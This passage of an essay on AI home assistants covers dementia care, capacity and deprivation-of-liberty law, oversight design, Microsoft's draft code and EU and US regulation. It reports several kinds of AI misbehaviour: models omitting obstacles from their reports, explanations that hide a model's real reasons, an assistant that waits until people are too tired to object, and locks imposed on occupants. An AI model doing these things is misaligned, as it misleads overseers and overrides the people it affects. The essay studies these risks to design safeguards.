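Under English law, nobody may treat Henrik as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help him have failed. Another person can then decide in his best interests, but she must involve him as far as she can and consider his past and present wishes and whether a less restrictive option would work as well.

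Henrik could also choose who will decide for him by giving Maria a lasting power of attorney while he still has capacity. She could then make decisions about his welfare only where he lacks capacity, or she reasonably believes he does. The attorney for such decisions must be an adult human, and the document can't let her appoint someone to replace her. Maria can use an assistant as a tool, but she can't make it her father's guardian, and having the administrator's password gives her no legal authority over him.

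The committee that monitors the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities reads Article 12 as pointing towards support alone, without anyone making decisions on the person's behalf. In its *General Comment No. 1 on Equal Recognition Before the Law* (2014), the committee states that an impairment must never be grounds for denying someone legal capacity. It still holds this view, and a collection by the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes its recommendation that North Korea abolish guardianship and "all forms of substituted decision-making".

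The committee's position has obvious appeal because other people have long used "best interests" to overrule disabled people who knew what they wanted. It is harder to apply when a man sets off through the snow in slippers for a job he left twenty years ago. Even repeated explanation may not help him decide, and someone has to act. When nobody can establish a person's wishes, the committee wants decisions based on the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences rather than a judgement about their interests.

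The two standards would often lead to the same decision about the snow, because Henrik presumably doesn't want to freeze. They could lead to different decisions about the wine. A carer thinking only of his health might water it down, whereas one trying to interpret his will would pour him a glass. Someone also has to choose between these standards for an assistant, and it is much easier to measure whether Henrik is healthy than whether he is living as he likes.

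### Depending on an assistant's judgement

Mild cognitive impairment is a noticeable decline in memory or thinking that leaves people largely independent. *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults* (London, Razin and colleagues, 2023) explains why an ordinary voice assistant may not help them much. To set a useful reminder, a person must foresee what she will forget and plan the steps, which requires the abilities that are declining. A proactive assistant could do this for her, but she would then rely on it to decide what matters.

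Their example is Ann, who is in her seventies and whose doctor has urged her over several visits to see a dietitian. When the doctor finds signs of diabetes and mentions healthier alternatives to sweets, Ann says, "what do I have to lose?" She is agreeing to see the dietitian, though neither of them mentions one at this visit. An assistant that summarised only their literal words would omit her commitment. London and colleagues call this a lack of moral discernment, meaning a failure to register a morally relevant fact or its importance. Ann also plans breakfast with her daughter before an appointment for which she must fast. Her calendar shows no clash because the two events are at different times.

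The language models of late 2026 would probably catch both problems if they had the earlier conversations, so this part of the argument has weakened. But better language skills don't settle what personal information an assistant may share, or with whom. Suppose Ann needs a lift to the doctor and her daughter is away. The assistant could ask another relative, but how much should it reveal about Ann's health? And what should it do if she has told it not to tell anyone that she smoked a cigarette?

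Trust is a problem because Ann can't easily check the assistant's work. Confirming everything herself would save her no effort, but if the assistant asks only when it detects a gap, it won't ask about a promise it missed. London and colleagues suggest that until such a system is highly reliable, it may be better to leave the complex thinking to the user, with a stricter standard for riskier tasks.

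Dependence can also change how Ann spends her time. An assistant that works well at quiet appointments but badly at crowded parties makes the appointments easier to attend. London and colleagues recommend checking periodically whether the activities an assistant supports are the ones its user values. A friend could check by asking Ann what she has stopped doing since she began using the assistant.

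They also argue that the provider should be a fiduciary, meaning it must put the user's interests before its own, as a doctor must. Ann gives it intimate information, could suffer badly from its mistakes and can't supervise it. Their paper covers only people who buy and run the assistant themselves. In Henrik's case, the assistant could also put Maria's interests before his, for example by locking his door to help her sleep. Her exhaustion matters, partly because he can't stay at home if she collapses, but she should weigh it openly and not present it as his need.

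### What older people and carers accept

Huang (2026), in *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults' Autonomy in Community Smart Care*, studied how smart care systems make older people in China feel. Huang interviewed 15 people, then ran an experiment in which 233 participants responded to descriptions of care. Participants given descriptions of high-intensity care felt more watched and less autonomous than those given descriptions of low-intensity care, and felt more strongly that the system was deciding for them.

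In a survey of 298 older people, those who thought algorithms were more deeply involved in their care reported less autonomy (standardised coefficient −0.356, a moderate association). People with better digital skills were less likely to feel that an intensive system had taken over their decisions, but their skills made no significant difference to whether they felt watched. Teaching people to use the system might therefore help them feel more in control of their decisions, but making them feel less watched probably requires monitoring them less.

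The survey alone can't show what causes what, since people who already feel powerless may notice the system more. The experiment deals with that problem, but its participants responded to descriptions. Neither part measured whether intensive care prevented accidents, which matters because some people would accept feeling watched in return for fewer falls.

Other evidence is more favourable to assistants. For *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*, Singh and Martin-Hammond (2026) held eight workshops in the United States in early 2024, with three older people and six unpaid carers in separate groups. Participants saw uses for voice assistants in daily health tasks, emotional support and companionship. They doubted that an assistant alone could meet complex care needs, and they worried about privacy, trust, cost and autonomy.

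Nine people are too few to represent older Americans, and everyone had to be already using voice assistants or interested in using them. Four of the six carers also described themselves as older adults, so the views of carers and older people are not fully separate. Some carers looked after people with dementia, who might have given different answers.

Families and staff can also misjudge what the monitored person accepts. *Are we ready for artificial intelligence health monitoring in elder care?* describes a study of an independent living complex where staff and monitored residents differed on the boundaries of privacy. In another study it cites, the longer people used a remote health monitor, the more they believed that people important to them wanted them to use it. Henrik might keep the assistant mainly to please Maria. She could find out by having someone else ask him.

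*Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies* raises the related question of whether it is fair to ask nursing home residents with so little experience of these systems to accept some of the heaviest monitoring. Henrik would learn more from a two-week trial than from a consent form, provided that Maria removes the sensors at the end unless he asks to keep them.

### The stove, the front door and the pills

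Maria has three specific worries about her father, and each has a mild remedy and a severe one.

| | Stove | Front door at night | Medication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk prevented | A fire, which could also kill neighbours | Getting lost, cold or hit by a car | Harm from missed or doubled doses |
| Liberty lost under the severe remedy | Cooking | Leaving his own home | Privacy, and the freedom to refuse a drug |
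| Mildest measure likely to work | Cutting off an unattended burner | An alert to someone nearby | A spoken reminder |

The stove is the easiest case. A cut-off for unattended burners suits Henrik for the same reasons it suits everyone else. He may not understand why the burner went out, so the assistant should tell him, and he should be able to turn it on again. The cut-off won't help if he stands at the stove and puts a plastic kettle on the gas. An induction hob would remove that danger without any AI, because it doesn't heat plastic. If he still has accidents, Maria could lock the hob only while he is alone, so he can still cook when somebody visits.

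How the assistant should handle the door depends largely on how far away help is. If Maria lives ten minutes away and Henrik walks at 4 km an hour, he could be nearly 700 metres from home before she gets there. That may be fine in a quiet village but not beside a main road. A sensor in the hall would give her a few more minutes. The assistant could also tell him that it is three in the morning, which may be enough to keep him at home. It shouldn't use a copy of Maria's voice, since he might think she was in the house and go looking for her.

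A night-time lock is defensible only when someone else in the house can open it at once, because anyone who couldn't reach Henrik in time after an alert couldn't let him out of a fire in time either. If he lives alone and alerts aren't enough, he needs a person there at night. For the many families who can't afford that, a door that sounds an alarm and opens after fifteen seconds of pushing might be the least bad option, because it gives him time to lose interest without trapping him.

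As with the missed dose described earlier, a closed pillbox doesn't show whether Henrik forgot his pills or decided against taking them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he is due two doses a day and forgets one in twenty. If the assistant rang Maria every time, she would get about 37 calls a year. If it gave him a spoken reminder first, and that worked four times out of five, she would get about 7.

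Before any call, the assistant should ask whether he has decided not to take the drug. If he has, and he understands the consequences, the decision is his, and the assistant can offer to arrange for him to talk to his doctor. If he is confused, the urgency depends on the medicine. A missed cholesterol tablet can wait for Maria's next visit, but missed insulin may not. For doubled doses, a locked dispenser is the gentle option, because keeping tomorrow's tablets closed until tomorrow barely restricts him and doesn't report him to anyone.

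### When a locked door deprives someone of liberty

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids the state to deprive people of their liberty except on specified grounds, by a lawful procedure and with access to a court. From 2014, under the *Cheshire West* decision, UK courts treated people who lacked capacity to agree to their care as deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they seemed content.

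On 2 June 2026, seven UK Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled that decision in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. Courts must now look at the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how carers apply them. In borderline cases, it helps to compare the situation with a prison cell. The judges also held that someone who lacks legal capacity can still validly consent to confinement if they have a basic awareness of their living arrangements and can show whether they are happy with them. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt.

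Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) report that the judges in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* counted locking a care home's doors to stop residents wandering into the street as a "fairly limited" restriction. For someone living at home in line with his wishes, a deprivation of liberty would require more, such as restraint, medication and seclusion together. However, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) quotes a passage in which the judges list electronic monitoring among the measures that carers could misuse, and accept that a deprivation of liberty can happen in a domestic setting.

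An earlier case resembles Henrik's. 39 Essex Chambers' *W City Council v Mrs L* (2015) describes a woman of 93 with Alzheimer's who had lived in her flat for about 39 years. She could open her front door and use the garden, which her family had enclosed with a fence and gates. If she left at night, door sensors would alert a daughter nearby, or the emergency services if the daughter wasn't available. The sensors had not gone off since they were installed. The judge called the case "finely balanced" but found that the arrangements restricted her liberty without depriving her of it. He applied the old test, so an alert like hers should carry less legal risk now.

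A lock that Henrik pulls at every night would be much more doubtful. The UK government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), lists attempts to leave as a form of objection and warns that compliance isn't automatically consent. If the arrangement amounts to a deprivation of liberty in his own home, a court has to authorise it. Article 5 also requires the state to bear some responsibility, but Kelly and colleagues note that officials' knowledge of a private confinement can be enough, so Maria might bring the lock within Article 5 by mentioning it to a social worker.

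When a man stops trying a locked door, it is hard to tell whether he is content or has given up because it never opens. The assistant's record of how often he tried the handle in the first weeks could be the best evidence of what he wanted. Someone other than the person who installed the lock should see that record.

Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities involved in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". Under the old test, people who couldn't ask for independent reviews got them regularly. The judges said this was no reason to stretch the meaning of deprivation of liberty. They may be right about the convention, but a person who is kept behind a locked door at home and doesn't complain is now less likely to get an independent visit.

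The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* still provides some protection. It counts restricting someone's movement as restraint whether or not he resists. A carer relying on the act must reasonably believe that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to him, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. If a man with dementia has never wandered, installing a lock because wandering is common in dementia would probably not meet these conditions.

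Article 5 also covers only physical liberty. Eldergill (2019), in *Are all incapacitated people confined in a hospital, care home*, insists that loss of liberty is distinct from loss of autonomy. An assistant that chose Henrik's meals, reported his drinking and ended his evenings at nine could take away much of his autonomy even if he were free to leave the house.

### Wishes from before the illness

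Suppose Henrik wrote, years before his diagnosis, that he never wanted anyone to track him. He now gets lost on walks, and he happily wears what he calls his medal, a watch that shows Maria where he is.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), would give great weight to the earlier statement. He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's who seemed remarkably happy. He argued that if she had refused life-prolonging treatment in advance, respecting her autonomy would mean following that refusal, because she made it when she could still judge her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that people who make such plans may know little about what dementia will be like for them, and that Margo, who is content, has interests now. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska added that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, even if they need help to act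 on their values.

Parfit's nobleman may have changed his mind because he learned something, whereas Henrik has changed partly because he has lost abilities, which favours his earlier wish. But Henrik may never again be able to look back on the decision, as Maria will when she looks back on Friday and is probably glad that the television lock held. Only Henrik as he is now, wearing the watch, will live with the decision.

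English law doesn't choose between them in general. Anyone deciding for Henrik must consider his past and present wishes, especially any relevant written statement. Such a statement doesn't bind the decision-maker unless it is a valid advance refusal of medical treatment. On confinement, the 2026 judgment usually gives decisive weight to how the person feels about it now.

It seems right to let him keep the watch, since he likes it and it could save his life. But Maria should think about why he once refused. If he hated the idea of his children checking up on him, she can respect that by looking at his location only when he is late home.

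An earlier request for restriction deserves less weight when the restriction would now cause distress. If Henrik had written "lock me in if I start to wander" and now stood crying at the door, his note would show that he cared about being safe. That would support paying for a night carer out of his savings, but it wouldn't make it acceptable to leave him locked in.

Such notes would be more useful if people wrote them after trying the devices. While Henrik can still decide, he could live with a door alert for a month and record what he thought of it and why. His reasons will still help Maria in five years, when the products have changed.

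A person's earlier wishes should count most when they no longer have a view. If Henrik once said he never wanted a camera in his bathroom, and now wouldn't notice one, Maria should keep cameras out of it.

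## Oversight, accountability and the law

Maria may intend to look up her father's location only when he is late home, but unless the watch keeps a record, Henrik cannot find out whether she also checks at lunchtime. Jonas could promise never to extend the lock on Maria's television. Such promises protect people better if somebody else can check them and the person affected can stop the assistant when it goes wrong.

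### The parts of an oversight system

Suppose the hospital cancels Maria's early shift but her calendar doesn't update. At midnight the assistant turns off the television and won't turn it back on, following a rule that Jonas set.

Maria first needs a way to stop the assistant. A pause button on the television or hub that works without a phone, password or account would return the appliances to manual use. Guests and cleaners could use it too, even when the administrator is asleep or abroad. Like any override, it fails if the assistant soon undoes it or reports it to Jonas. It also fails if the hub is in a locked cupboard. The button would also defeat any lock Maria had set for herself, so such a lock could keep its fifteen-minute wait. Only the person a lock restricts should be able to choose that exception.

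A log would let her find out the next morning what happened. An entry might read: "Television off, 00:00. Rule: early nights. Set by Jonas, 3 November." This would reveal rules that somebody changed without telling her, and a log of who looked up Henrik's location would show Maria's searches. The log could itself become another surveillance record, so it should cover what the assistant and its administrator did, and as little as possible about everyone else. People won't read 300 entries a month, so a short list of the times the assistant restricted someone would be more useful, with the full record available if there is a complaint.

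A stated reason lets Maria spot the mistake that night. She can contradict "you have an early shift", but there is little to contradict in "optimising your evening". Even a clear, plausible reason can be wrong. The assistant should also say whose goal it is pursuing, especially if it is a sponsor's. Chandra and Navneet (2025), in *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI*, warn that generic or technical explanations may not be enough for older people, children and neurodivergent users. Henrik might need a single spoken sentence, while Maria would want to see the calendar entry.

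The assistant should not be able to change some limits, such as the rule against locking people in. Writing these limits into a language model's instructions is weak protection, because the model can misinterpret the instructions and someone who takes over the account can rewrite them. A door lock that has no command for trapping anyone inside is safer. However, the manufacturer could still add such a command in an update, and fixed limits only cover dangers that somebody foresaw.

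A person should review the case before the agent takes a serious measure, such as a lockout or a report to someone outside the home. This catches mistakes that depend on things the sensors can't detect. Review can fail through approval fatigue. Suppose the agent asks a reviewer to approve twenty actions a day, and one in 400 is a mistake. A mistake will come up about once every twenty days, and the reviewer will probably be approving requests without reading them long before the first one. If the agent asked only about lockouts, the reviewer might get two requests a month and read both. When nobody answers, the agent should leave the appliance alone.

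Automatic expiry deals with rules that outlive their purpose, such as a bedtime set for a job Maria has left. A company can undermine it by letting people renew everything with one tap. Expiry can also remove something useful, so it should apply to restrictions on people and not to safety devices. The cut-off on Henrik's stove, for example, should not lapse just because he ignored a message.

### What an outside audit can find

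Some faults cannot be detected from inside one home. If an assistant had learned to wait until people were too tired to object, Maria would notice only that her television went off at 12:10. An auditor with records from 10,000 homes could see that switch-off times kept moving towards the hours when people overrode the assistant least often.

Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, propose a way of scoring AI agents that could be a starting point. Raters judge what an agent does and ignore its stated intentions. They interrupt it mid-task, and independent reviewers try to reconstruct its actions from the logs. Each criterion is worth 0, 1 or 2 points, which produce a score out of ten on each of five dimensions. Preserving the user's autonomy counts for 25% of the total, and accountability for 15%. Pallikala and Hariprasad haven't yet tried the scheme on any agent.

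Averaging the scores is a problem for a household assistant. One of the four criteria for autonomy is whether the agent lets people intervene. If an assistant scores 0 on that and full marks on everything else, it gets 10 × 6/8 = 7.5 for autonomy and 0.25 × 7.5 + 0.75 × 10 ≈ 9.4 out of 10 overall. A customer who saw only the overall score would be unlikely to guess that nobody can stop the assistant. Pallikala and Hariprasad want the evidence reported alongside the scores, which would help, but an assistant should not pass without a working stop control.

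Buyers also learn little from an audit if the company picks the auditor, supplies a specially prepared device, or changes the software the following week. Auditors should buy the product in a shop and test it again after major updates.

### When the administrator is the source of the harm

Most of these safeguards work only if the administrator wants the assistant to behave well. If Jonas wants to control Maria, he is also the person who approves and renews the lock. An auditor who checks the log for faults won't find any, because the assistant did what he intended.

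It would help if a man who holds the account couldn't delete log entries or hide them from his partner, and if she could complain to the company without using his account. But if she is frightened, she may not dare to press a pause button that he can see, and reading the log could be risky too. For competent adults, it seems better to leave out appliance locks they haven't personally asked for than to supervise the use of such locks, since there would then be much less to oversee.

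That rule would occasionally block something reasonable, but this seems a minor drawback. If Jonas's flatmate kept falling asleep with the gas on, Jonas couldn't lock him out of using the stove and would have to rely on an automatic cut-off or talk to him.

### How much oversight each step needs

Applying every safeguard to every action would be a nuisance, and people would soon switch most of them off. Ding and colleagues suggest that routine, low-risk, reversible tasks may justify almost complete delegation, while health and other high-stakes matters may require an explanation, consent or referral to a person. For a household, that could mean the following minimum:

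| What the assistant does | Oversight it needs |
|---|---|
| Reminds Maria of her shift | A reason, and a way for her to stop the reminders |
| Dims the lights, or switches off a television that she can restart | The same, plus the pause button and the log |
| Reports on her to Jonas | Her agreement in advance, a copy of each report, and a record of who read it |
| Locks an appliance | A reason, the pause button, the log, fixed limits, review by a person, an expiry date and an outside audit |

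Giving Jonas the report needs more oversight than dimming the lights, which Maria can turn back up. Although the report leaves her in full control of every appliance, she can't undo the disclosure once Jonas has read it.

Chandra and Navneet describe a principle called "decide-to-delegate", under which people choose when to hand over control and can always take it back. This works well for the person who delegated. Maria never handed over control, so she needs the power to stop an arrangement that somebody else made.

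### Why an assistant can't vouch for itself

If Jonas asks the assistant what it did, its answer may leave out problems it ran into. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two of the company's tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI adds that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

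In a household, for example, Jonas might set a rule that the assistant must ask Maria before it turns off the television. If someone has muted the speaker, the assistant can't ask her. If it turns off the television anyway and reports "Television off at midnight," the report is true, but Jonas will assume that the assistant asked Maria and that she agreed.

A home assistant with suitable instructions might report such problems reliably. But an omission is harder to catch than a false statement, because the reader doesn't know what to look for.

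The assistant's explanations may also be unreliable. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to pick (A) on new questions, and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern. Those models are long out of date, but a fluent explanation still shows only that a model can justify an action, and may have little to do with why it acted.

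The main record of the assistant's actions should come from the appliances. The television can record when it received a command, and the speaker can record whether it played the assistant's question. A simple program, separate from the assistant, can compare these records with the assistant's report. If the television logged 31 switch-offs in a month and the assistant reported only 28, somebody should look into the other three. The assistant's account is still useful for working out where to look.

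### Whose control Microsoft's draft code protects

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models and opened a six-week consultation. The code's overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control over AI, according to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models.

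*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the main provisions of Microsoft's code. Models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide traces of their actions from human auditors. Autonomous work has an agreed stopping point, after which a model needs fresh authorisation to continue. A model must let a task fail if completing it would require meaningfully violating the code.

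Much of this would be valuable in a home. The stopping point resembles an expiry date. If an assistant could get Maria to bed only by evading a legitimate stop command, it would have to leave her on the sofa. According to IT-Online's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026), any secondary agents must also honour shutdown instructions and work under limits at least as strict as the main agent's. Otherwise the assistant might stop when told to while an agent in the television kept running.

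But human control of the assistant doesn't mean that Maria has control. Under the code, its own rules come first, then operators' policies, then users' preferences. Operators are the companies and individuals that build products on Microsoft's models, so the company that makes the assistant outranks everyone in the home. The ranking doesn't settle what happens when two users disagree, or what an occupant who isn't a user can do. IT-Online describes the ban on resisting shutdown as protecting "authorised people". Jonas is presumably one of them, but Maria may not be. A model could follow Jonas's orders to keep Maria's television locked while fully complying with the code and remaining under human control.

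Another provision might work against Maria. Hennis explains that web pages, files, tool outputs and messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default. This is a sensible defence against hijacking, since it should stop a malicious web page from unlocking the front door. But if the product passes everything it hears to the model as sensor data, Maria's shout of "stop" could arrive as a tool output. The maker would have to set up the system to recognise that people in the room can give it instructions.

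Microsoft could fix most of this by adding a rule that any adult may stop an action that restricts them. Microsoft isn't yet using the draft in training, and plans a revised version towards the end of the year that is meant to guide models from 2027. The draft doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, and it doesn't change anyone's legal duties. Hennis advises companies to treat it as evidence and not as a control, which seems right for households too.

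Microsoft tests its most advanced models for a related danger, which its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) calls "harmful manipulation", meaning a model's ability to strategically distort people's behaviour or beliefs at scale. An assistant in a million homes could operate at that scale, but this kind of assessment would be much less likely to detect a model that helped one man wear down one woman.

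### What the EU AI Act bans

Unlike a company's own code of conduct, the European Union's AI Act is legally binding. The Act bans some practices, including two kinds of influence on behaviour. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) concerns manipulation. A system breaks it only if all of these are true:

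1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
3. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), it doesn't require the system to use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025) explain both provisions. They don't bind the courts but show how the Commission reads the law.

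This covers products as different as an internet allowance that shrinks imperceptibly each day, as in Google's patent application, and the midnight lock that Jonas sets on Maria's television.

The Act applies to these devices only if they count as AI systems, which means they must infer how to produce their outputs and not only follow fixed rules written by people. A system that learns how large a cut in its allowance each family will overlook probably qualifies, but a timer that subtracts a minute a day probably doesn't. The timer could therefore fall outside the Act while doing much the same thing to the family.

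The shrinking allowance might satisfy the requirement about technique. "Subliminal" usually describes an image or sound too brief or faint to notice, whereas the family can see that the internet has gone off but not that the allowance is smaller than yesterday's. The method seems easier to call purposefully manipulative if the designer made the steps small so that nobody would object. The Commission also reads the requirement as covering systems that pick up manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, which matters for an assistant that learns from results. The announced lock on Maria's television does not meet this requirement, because nothing about it is hidden or false.

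Distortion is harder to establish in both cases. The law was written for situations in which people make bad decisions, and neither product needs anyone to make a decision. When the allowance runs out, the internet stops. One could argue that the family decided each day to keep the app and would have decided otherwise if they had known about the schedule. That is plausible for the family that agreed over dinner to "less time online", but not for the one that read the full schedule in January. Maria's lock doesn't impair her ability to make an informed decision to watch another episode; it stops her from acting on it. A product that compels people can therefore fall outside a ban on manipulation because it is more restrictive.

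The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't protect Maria either. An assistant that waits until she is exhausted exploits a weakness, but the ban covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. It might protect Henrik, because dementia is a disability. If a company sold a keypad lock for his front door that kept him inside because he could no longer use keypads, a lawyer could argue that it exploits his condition. The argument about harm would be strong if he lived alone and couldn't get out in a fire.

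Most complaints would fail because they could not show significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, whether it builds up over time, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Losing an hour of television falls far short of this threshold. The Commission considers even a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefits outweigh it, provided the chatbot has no hidden purpose beyond promoting health.

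By that reasoning, hidden dimming that gets Maria to bed would probably be lawful. This leaves a wide gap between what the Act bans and what many philosophers would call manipulation. Some gap is sensible, since a €35 million fine would be excessive for a speaker designed to seem sulky. But the smoking example relies on the benefit to the user, a defence any paternalist could offer, and gives little weight to whether she would have agreed. A hidden sponsor would change the result only if the harm were also serious, for instance if the shrinking allowance pushed a poor family into paying hundreds of euros for extra data.

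### Whether Article 14 reaches the home

Article 14 of the Act comes much closer to the safeguards Maria needs. It requires that people be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The oversight must match the system's risk and degree of autonomy. But the article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and an assistant that controls lights and televisions isn't on that list.

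Some features could make a home agent high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's high-risk list includes systems meant to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, which would cover the one that works out whether Sue is sad. Detecting that Maria is tired wouldn't count, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. The list also includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, which might cover software sold to check how fast a nanny responds to a crying baby, and insurers' systems for pricing health or life insurance. A safety component in a gas hob could also be high-risk if EU product law requires an outside body to assess it.

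Even then, the duties fall on companies. The Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so Jonas has no obligations under it. A maker might have to include a stop button, but nobody at home would have to let Maria use it.

Article 14 also faces a delay. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from August 2027 to safety components in products. The Commission proposed postponing it in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The agreement did not change the two bans on influencing behaviour. The delay makes little difference to most household assistants, because Article 14 would not cover them anyway.

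Pallikala and Hariprasad map their autonomy score onto Article 14 and suggest using the score to assess compliance. A company could also voluntarily apply Article 14's standard to a product that the law doesn't class as high-risk. This might be Article 14's most useful effect on homes in the next few years, since it gives buyers and consumer groups a list of requirements to ask about.

### American consumer-protection law

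The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. Its main tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, an older and more general law that bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

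The rule on deception doesn't require significant harm, so it would cover some cases that Article 5 misses. If a maker advertises that customers can always override their thermostats and then locks the thermostats during a heatwave, the case is fairly simple. A shrinking allowance could be deceptive if the company hid the schedule from the buyer. But if Jonas knew what he was buying, nobody deceived him, and Maria wasn't the customer.

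The FTC's unfairness test fits the case of a resident who can't override an appliance lock in one respect, because she can't reasonably avoid the harm. It is harder to show that the injury is substantial. The FTC can count a small harm to a large number of people as substantial, but it doesn't ordinarily count emotional harm or trivial annoyance, so a lock that spoiled a million evenings might or might not meet the test.

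In 2017 the television maker Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle charges by the FTC and New Jersey that its sets had recorded what people watched without their consent. In 2016 the FTC looked into Nest's decision to shut down the Revolv smart-home hub, which made customers' hubs useless. FTC staff were concerned that disabling a device people had bought could cause them substantial injury they couldn't avoid. They closed the matter without action, partly because Revolv had sold few hubs and Nest was offering refunds. A company that remotely disables an appliance can therefore face FTC scrutiny, although the Revolv case set no precedent about locks that an administrator chooses.

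Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, though many states have similar laws that allow it. California's privacy law goes further by not recognising consent that a company obtains through a "dark pattern", an interface that substantially impairs people's choices. Since January 2026, Texas has also banned AI systems designed to encourage suicide, violence or crime. The ban requires proof of intent and covers only extreme outcomes, so it is even less likely than the European standard to apply to Maria's television.

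The most relevant proposal is probably the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission's work programme schedules for the last quarter of 2026. It is meant to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. Because it is about consumers, it may protect Jonas from the company better than it protects Maria from Jonas. A law could close that gap by requiring any device that restricts people to have a stop control that anyone present can use.

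### Who answers for a wrong lockout

Suppose a utility orders a two-hour lock on the heating one January evening. The thermostat should release the lock if the room gets too cold, but the maker's latest update broke that function, and the lock never ends. Jonas has turned off the low-temperature warning because it kept waking him. By morning the spare room is at 9°C, and Maria's visiting grandmother is in hospital with hypothermia.

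The maker bears the most responsibility, because it controlled the function that failed. New EU product liability rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product, and make manufacturers liable for injuries from defects even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. A maker is also liable for a defect introduced by an update after the sale, if it controlled the update.

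The grandmother would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. A court can order the maker to hand over evidence and, if the maker refuses, can presume that the product was defective. An independent log would help a great deal, because without one the maker might be the only party that knows what the thermostat did.

Jonas's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker owes her, although the maker may be able to recover part of the money from him. His liability depends on national negligence law. Turning off an annoying warning is a fairly ordinary mistake, especially if nobody told him that the lock relied on it. Leaving her there when he knew about the cold would be much worse.

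The utility decided to impose the lock, so it should have checked that the devices would release safely. If it sold the thermostat under its own name, it could be liable as the manufacturer. Otherwise, the claim would normally rest on negligence. Its contract with Jonas might limit what he can recover, but shouldn't ordinarily waive the rights of a guest who never saw it. The Commission proposed separate rules to make negligence claims about AI easier, but withdrew them in 2025.

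In the United States, the outcome would depend more on the state. American courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product for this purpose. The AI LEAD Act, a bill two senators introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and allow people to sue over them in federal court.

When an administrator uses a lock to hurt someone, the product may have worked as designed, so the right response is mostly criminal or family law. In England and Wales, repeated controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or close relative is a crime if it has a serious effect on the victim, and a pattern of locked appliances could be part of the evidence. The maker would still deserve some blame if it had sold a lock that one adult could use against another and had given the other no way to override it.

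Most wrong lockouts will be far less serious. Maria loses an hour of television because of a shift that the hospital had cancelled, and no court will compensate her. The new EU rules cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, but not annoyance. Since no individual will sue over such mistakes, a company has little financial reason to prevent them.

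The maker could promise by contract to pay €20 to whoever was present each time an appliance lock ignored the pause button or ran past its expiry date. These failures are easy to establish from the appliance's record, without anyone judging whether the user should have been in bed. A company with 10,000 such failures a year would owe €200,000, and it would have to start counting them.
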